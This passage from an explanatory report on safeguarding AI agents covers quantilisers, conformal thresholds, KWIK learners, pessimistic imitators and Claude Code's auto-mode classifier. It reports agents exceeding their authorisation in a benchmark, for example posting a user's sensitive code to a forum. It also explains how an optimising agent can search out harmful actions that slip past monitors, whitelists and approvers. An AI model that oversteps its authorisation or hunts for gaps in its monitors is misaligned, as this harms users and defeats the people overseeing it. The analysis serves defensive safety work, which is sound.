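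*LipSim* (2023) offers an image distance with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee covers fewer comparisons as the permitted changes grow, from about 65% for the smallest changes tested to 21% for the largest. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) shows that text has the same weakness, since small spelling changes can mislead CLIP's text encoder.

The attacks on images use the encoder's internal calculations, which an agent wouldn't normally have access to if the whitelist were a separate system. Harmful cases that pass are much harder to find for an agent that learns only whether each request passed. The figures are therefore closer to a worst case than to the error rate designers should expect in ordinary use.

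### Agents that exceed their authorisation

Agents often go beyond what people have authorised even when nobody trains them to look for loopholes. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that collects 44 documented cases of this and expands them into 286 tasks. Each task defines what counts as finishing the job and which actions would exceed the user's instructions. The agent can take those actions in the test environment, but never needs them to finish. In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the answer, but also posts the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

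The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three software frameworks, with 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs, and the rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completing the task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authorisation. Reasoning effort made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

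In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. In another 87 pairs, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions planted in the environment (17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because some agents may ask more than others, and some tasks may prompt more questions.

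None of these agents faced a whitelist, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often they would get past one. Its results can still be used to estimate how much a whitelist would have to catch. If 19.2% of 10,000 runs included an unauthorised action and a whitelist stopped 99% of those runs, about 19 would still get through. The true rate of overstepping may be higher, because the researchers counted only the actions they had listed in advance. The tasks were also short, with a five-minute limit.

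### Quantilisers

If the problem comes from always taking the best-scoring option, designers could have the agent search less hard. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a precise way to do this, called a quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution γ over actions, such as how often people would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to γ.

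A quantiliser never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does. If c(*a*) ≥ 0 is the harm done by action *a*, its expected harm is therefore

Σ P(*a*) c(*a*) ≤ Σ [γ(*a*)/q] c(*a*) = (1/q) × the expected harm under γ.

The designers don't need to know c. With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and with q = 0.01, it is at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other strategy achieves a higher expected score within the same limit.

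In the server example, the trusted distribution could be the clean-up plans that people would propose and the whitelist would accept. Suppose these plans free anything from 0 to 100 GB, with every amount equally likely. As before, 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and the harmful plans free the most space. Suppose also that the damage from one harmful plan equals the benefit of freeing 10,000 GB.

| How the agent chooses | Average space freed | Chance of harm | Average value after harm |
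|---|---|---|---|
| One plan at random | 50 GB | 0.01% | 49 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 95 GB | 0.1% | 85 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 99.5 GB | 1% | −0.5 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.001 | 99.95 GB | 10% | −900 |
| Best of 100,000 plans | Almost 100 GB | 99.995% | −9,900 |

The first step, from a random plan to q = 0.1, brings most of the benefit for a small increase in risk. Going further adds at most 5 GB and makes the agent worse than useless. The best value of q here is about 0.14, but designers could calculate it only because the example supplies the rate and severity of harm. Without those figures, they would see free space increase with every row of the table. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that q is a knob that seems to improve performance while it increases the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

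The limit on each action's probability is much stronger than a limit on KL divergence. A quantiliser's divergence from the trusted distribution γ is ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. A different policy with the same divergence could take an action 10% of the time even though γ takes it less than once in 10²¹ choices.

The guarantee weakens when an agent makes many decisions. The agent described earlier could delete audit records by compressing them into archives and then deleting old archives. If it quantilises each step separately with q = 0.1, it may take this harmful pair of steps 100 times as often as the trusted distribution would. For harm that requires 20 particular steps, the factor is 10²⁰, which is no protection. Quantilising complete plans keeps the factor at 10, but improves each step much less. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions with many steps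 by assuming that harms are independent, which isn't true when harm arises only from a combination of steps.

The guarantee also depends on what the score leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true value of an action into the score the agent sees and a hidden part. Quantilisation gives the best guarantee if the hidden part can be very bad but not very good. If it can also be extremely good, the trusted distribution may look harmless on average only because rare benefits offset rare disasters. A quantiliser could then keep the disasters without the benefits, so only pure imitation has any guarantee.

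Carey tested quantilisers in three simple games, using recorded human play as the trusted distribution. In each game, an agent that maximised the visible score did well on that score but badly at the real task. In a pinball game, for instance, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and scored points indefinitely. The quantilisers did better than these agents in all three games.

A quantiliser with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of those was pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilisers had to learn from a limited number of recordings, and the top 1% of the 380 pinball games is fewer than four games.

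*When to use quantilization* adds that the method suits only tasks where doing moderately better than people is enough. If the trusted distribution produces a good solution once in a million attempts, q must be about one in a million, and the expected harm can grow a millionfold. People must also have put everything important into either the score or their demonstrations. A learned imitator may not meet this condition, because its small errors in predicting people become part of γ, and the quantiliser can multiply them too.

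Finally, *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds another agent. MIRI's partial answer is that a quantiliser will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under γ. This condition may not hold for a programming agent, because programmers write and run optimisers as part of their ordinary work.

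## Setting the threshold, combining measures and asking people

The harder an agent searches, the smaller the threshold has to be, and a smaller threshold requires people to approve more examples or answer more questions. Designers can ease this trade-off by setting the threshold from data, using several measures at once, or letting the system ask a person when it is unsure.

### What a tight threshold costs

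Suppose an encoder describes each action with k features, each running from 0 to 1, so the possible actions fill a k-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Let the distance between two actions be their largest difference on any feature. With a threshold of 0.05, one approved example covers a box with sides of 0.1, so covering the whole cube takes 10ᵏ approved examples.

| Features | Approved examples needed | Reviewing time at 10 seconds each |
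|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 6 | 1 million | 116 days without a break |
| 10 | 10 billion | About 3,200 years |

Each added feature may separate some harmful actions from harmless ones, but it multiplies the number of approvals by ten. With k features, halving the threshold multiplies the number of approvals by 2ᵏ, which is 4 for two features and 1,024 for ten.

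Routine work clusters in a few parts of the cube, so several hundred examples might cover most of an agent's ordinary week. But 1,000 examples cover at most a ten-millionth of a ten-feature cube, so the agent would have to ask about almost anything new. Designers can drop features that don't matter, as the pattern for build logs ignores the build number, but dropping one that does matter causes false acceptances.

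*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) measures a similar drawback in classifiers that decide which permissions an agent needs for a task. A network trained for the purpose withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, compared with 11% for Claude Haiku, a general-purpose model that saw only a few examples. The trained network generally left less risk from unnecessary permissions, but at most 84% of tasks went through automatically with it, compared with 86–90% with Haiku.

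### Calibrating the threshold on harmful cases

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods for attaching an error rate to almost any score. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, as *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) recounts. The version most useful for a whitelist appears in Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. They compare a new case with n reference cases and calculate

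p = (1 + number of reference cases at least as extreme as the new one) / (n + 1).

Bates and colleagues use normal data as the reference, which limits false alarms. A whitelist's designers worry more about false acceptances, so they should use harmful cases instead:

1. Collect 99 harmful actions that played no part in choosing the distance or the approved examples.
2. Measure how far each one is from its nearest approved example.
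3. For a new action, count how many of the 99 are at least as close to an approved example as it is. Accept it only if the count is at most 4, so that p is at most (1 + 4)/100, or 5%.

If the new action is a harmful one from the same source, it is equally likely to hold any rank when all 100 harmful actions are ordered by closeness. It passes only if it is among the closest five, which happens at most 5% of the time. This limit holds even with a poor distance measure, but a poor measure makes the rule refuse more harmless actions. With edit distance, for example, harmful commands such as candidate B are so close to the approved command that the rule would have to refuse C, which deletes a disposable log.

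The lowest error rate that n harmful cases can support is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 0.1% requires 999 of them. The share of accepted actions that are harmful is different from this limit. If 1% of proposed actions are harmful and the rule accepts 5% of those and 60% of the harmless ones, about 1 accepted action in 1,200 is harmful.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 cases the designers might have collected. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the formula for how the true rate varies between sets. With 99 cases, about one set in ten produces a true rate above 8%. The paper recommends about 1,000 cases for most purposes.

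A team tests every new action against the same calibration set, so an unlucky set produces too many errors across all of them. Treating the results as independent can then push the error rate well above its intended level. In one calculation by Bates and colleagues, a standard test that combined many such results had an error rate of 20.5% instead of 5%. They offer a stricter method whose limit on errors holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but it detects fewer of the actions that differ from the approved examples.

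The errors may also all fall on one kind of action. If a tenth of the harmful cases are changes to settings, like candidate D, the rule could accept half of them and still meet the 5% limit, provided it accepted no other harmful cases. Designers can calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of action, but then they need enough harmful cases of each kind.

### When an optimiser chooses the case

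The 5% limit depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new case could have swapped places with any of the 99 without changing the probabilities. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring permitted action breaks this condition. If each harmful action has a 5% chance of passing, an agent that considers 100 independent harmful actions has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that passes. If the agent proposes only actions that pass, every harmful action it proposes is a false acceptance.

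Statisticians met the same problem in protein design, where a model learns from past experiments and then chooses the next molecule to test. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls this feedback covariate shift, because the new case depends on the data used to calibrate the prediction. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that conformal methods can in theory handle any such dependence. The general method takes far too much computation to be practical, but the paper derives workable versions for particular kinds of agent.

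Those methods cover an agent whose policy for choosing actions is already fixed. Using the predictions to select the policy brings the problem back, because selection favours policies whose risk the data happen to understate. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) offers a fix for designers who have a safe policy and records of its actions. It estimates a new policy's risk by weighting each recorded action by how often the new policy would take it relative to the safe one. If 2 of 1,000 recorded actions caused harm, and the new policy would take both harmful actions ten times as often, its estimated risk is 2%.

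The method then caps these weights. It starts with a cap that keeps the agent close to the safe policy and raises it only while the estimated risk, plus a safety margin, stays within the user's limit. Like a quantiliser, the resulting policy can't make any action much more likely than it is under the safe policy, and it takes only actions that the safe policy sometimes takes. In molecule design tests, moderate limits sometimes improved the results because the agent wasted fewer attempts on designs that couldn't work. The guarantee applies to average risk, and it requires known action probabilities and an environment that responds to actions as it did before.

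### Combining several measures

Designers who don't trust any single measure can use several. Suppose they measure the text of a command and its effects within a day, each on a scale from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.5. The text distances for A, B and C below are edit distances divided by 20, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Candidate | Text distance | Effect distance | All must accept | Any may accept | Average at most 0.5 |
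|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmless) | 0.05 | 0 | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| B (harmful) | 0.15 | 0.8 | Refuse | Permit | Permit |
| C (harmless) | 1 | 0 | Refuse | Permit | Permit |
| D (harmful) | 0.95 | 0 | Refuse | Permit | Permit |

Requiring every measure to accept stops both harmful candidates, B and D, but also refuses C. Accepting an action when any measure accepts it lets through every action that even one measure wrongly accepts. Averaging lets B's close match in wording offset its very different effect. The averages for B and D are both 0.475 and the average for C is 0.5, so any threshold that refuses B and D also refuses C.

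The measures should also all match the new action to the same approved example, just as the start and end of a change must come from the same approved change. Otherwise, a command could match one approval in its wording and another in its effect, even though neither approval covers it.

If two measures each accept 1% of harmful actions, requiring an action to pass both cuts the rate to 0.01%, but only if their errors are independent. If both accept the same harmful actions, the rate stays at 1%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between their errors raises the rate from 0.01% to 0.11%. Some correlation is likely, since measures often share training data.

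Even if the measures' errors are independent, an agent can still search for actions that all of them get wrong. Cutting the rate of such actions from 1% to 0.01% only makes the search about a hundred times longer, which helps less against a strong agent than a weak one.

Measures based on different evidence are less likely to fail together. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests an automated approver that receives a proposed command and a short report of what the command did in an isolated copy of the system. In one case, the report showed that a command the user had requested also deleted three database tables. The approver took about 3 seconds with or without the report. The isolated run added about half a second for each command the approver allowed.

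### Flagging and saying "I don't know"

When measures disagree, a system can ask a person instead of deciding. On Arbital, Yudkowsky distinguishes two tasks for a conservative planner. It could try to make a plan with few unusual steps, or it could make the best plan it can and flag the unusual steps for its user. Flagging is useful when an unusual step has advantages, for instance if every conventional plan would have more side effects. He adds that flagging has the usual problems of relying on users to check plans.

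In the comments, a reader asked whether a conservative concept was just a classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives. Yudkowsky replied that the examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed, so the AI may lack the information to work out what people meant. Another comment linked the idea to KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which makes that lack of information explicit.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a KWIK learner as one that may answer "I don't know" a limited number of times but must otherwise be accurate. The probability of it giving even one wrong answer must stay below a chosen limit. This guarantee holds even when an adversary picks the cases, so unlike the conformal guarantee, it still holds when an agent searches for mistakes.

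In the simplest general method, the learner keeps every rule that fits the answers so far. If the remaining rules agree on a new case, the learner gives their answer. Otherwise, it asks. In Yudkowsky's number game, four rules fit the answers. All four reject 4, so the learner rejects it without asking. Only one rejects 7, so the learner asks, and a "yes" eliminates that rule. Every question eliminates at least one rule, so with four rules the learner asks at most three questions.

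Realistic rules can require many more questions. A learner that only memorises answers needs one question for every possible case, like a whitelist of exact commands. Suppose instead that an action is acceptable if it has all the properties on some unknown list, chosen from n yes-or-no properties such as "the file is in `/tmp`". Li and colleagues note that the number of questions a KWIK learner needs may then grow like 2^(n/2), which is about a million for n = 40.

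A learner that may guess "no" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes (41) on the same problem. This suits a whitelist, because a mistaken "no" is only a needless refusal. The learner starts by requiring every property of the first approved example, and whenever people overturn a refusal, it drops the requirements that the action failed. It makes no false acceptances if the true criterion is a list of required properties, but somebody has to notice and correct each mistaken refusal. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners between the two kinds, which can avoid many questions by making a few mistakes.

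Disagreement among reviewers also increases the number of questions needed. By Li and colleagues' formula, it can take 738 answers to estimate, to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, what share of reviewers would approve a single case. A learner that looks for the most informative question may also ask a strange one. *Reliable prediction*, an essay on AI alignment, suggests drawing questions from a realistic model of the cases people meet.

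KWIK learning assumes that the true rule is among those the learner considers. If acceptability depends on a property missing from the description, all the remaining rules can give the same wrong answer, so the learner won't ask a person.

### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply the same idea to an agent that copies a person, whom they call the demonstrator. The agent considers many models of how the demonstrator chooses actions, and gives more weight to those that have predicted the demonstrator well. It then acts as follows:

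1. Rank the models by weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of these top models assigns to it.
3. Use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose two models remain on the server.

| | Delete log | Compress log | Delete audit record | Ask |
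|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Second model | 60% | 35% | 5% | |
| Imitator | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |

The imitator won't delete the audit record on its own, because one plausible model predicts that the demonstrator never would. Because the models disagree, the imitator has a 10% chance of asking a person what to do.

If the true model starts with weight w, it stays among the top models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. With w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, this is at least 99%. As long as it stays there, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. An event the demonstrator would never cause therefore remains impossible, provided the environment responds to both in the same way.

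The guarantee is much weaker for events that are merely unlikely. With the same w and α, ten possible actions and 100 steps, the bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about e^(−130,000,000).

The limit on asking is also loose. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

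where the sum runs over all time. Because the total is finite, the probability of asking must eventually fall towards zero. But with the figures above, the right-hand side is about 2.4 × 10²⁰, so the theorem would let the imitator ask at every step for longer than anyone could wait.

It did far better in a small simulation, where the demonstrator chose restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency. With about half a million possible models, the imitator asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, which covered roughly 4% of the clients' requests. No client left in any of the 20 runs. However, the true model was among those the imitator considered, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is a real person.

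The pessimistic imitator would also fix a weakness of KL penalties, which is that an agent can stay close to an imitation of people while doing things those people would never do. In their 2024 paper on this weakness, Cohen and colleagues proved that any policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator, as long as the true model is among the top models. The imitator then never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so a policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator.

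Nobody knows how to build a practical version for a large language model. An obvious substitute is to train several networks and take the lowest probability any of them gives. The 2024 paper describes this as a possible step forward, but expresses hesitation about endorsing it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Networks with similar training may make the same mistake, and then the agent won't ask a person.

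### Rules and a classifier in Claude Code

The programming agent Claude Code now combines rules with a learned judgement. New interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. In this mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order of checks. Allow rules let through tools that only read or search, and specific commands the user has approved. Most edits inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them. The remaining actions go to the classifier, which assesses their likely effects and whether the user authorised them. Deny rules block actions in every mode, and Anthropic notes that the program, not the model, enforces permission rules.

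Rules alone would miss a lot. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security instructions that programmers had written for Claude Code in plain language. Built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them by an automated count, and manual checks indicated that the true share was lower. For example, an instruction never to save secrets in a repository depends on a file's contents, which permission patterns don't inspect.

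The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and tends to block. The second reasons more carefully, but only about actions that the first would block. An action therefore goes ahead if either stage accepts it, and the results show the drawback of that rule.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000) | Overeager actions missed (52) | Simulated data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
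| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The test included only 52 overeager actions, which are real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, so the result is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Sometimes it relied on the user's approval of a similar action, which is the basic risk of approval by resemblance. These tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, and the default is now Sonnet 5, so current rates may differ.

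When the classifier blocks an action, the agent may look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks for the user's input. Allowing retries keeps an occasional needless refusal from ending a long job, and the limits restrict how long the agent can search for something the classifier will accept.

### How much people catch

Every method of asking relies on the person giving a considered answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this with 1,053 paid testers. While they worked on a coding task, without knowing what the study measured, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%).

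| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester missed it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Both missed 110 commands, compared with about 100 expected if their errors had been independent. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so they added little as a second check.

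The testers also became less careful. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A tighter threshold can therefore make a system less safe. Suppose a loose rule refers 70% of dangerous actions to a person who stops 17% of those, or about 12% of all dangerous actions. A strict rule might refer 99%, but if the extra prompts make the person less careful and they stop only 5% of those, only about 5% of all dangerous actions are stopped.

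People can also respond to frequent prompts by widening the whitelist. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own allow rules for shell commands, and many of these rules permitted almost anything. Auto mode does not apply the broadest ones.

Anthropic tested its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects at stake. Data from real use also favored auto mode, but they are weaker evidence because users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes and a model graded the harm. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included severe harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the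 study.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans may instead just contain more to disagree with, since people often reject things because of taste rather than danger. Still, the difference is a reason to ask a few questions about whole plans and their effects rather than ask about every command. Anthropic still recommends that users review individual actions when they involve high-stakes changes to live systems, and the study suggests that users will do this well only if such requests are rare.
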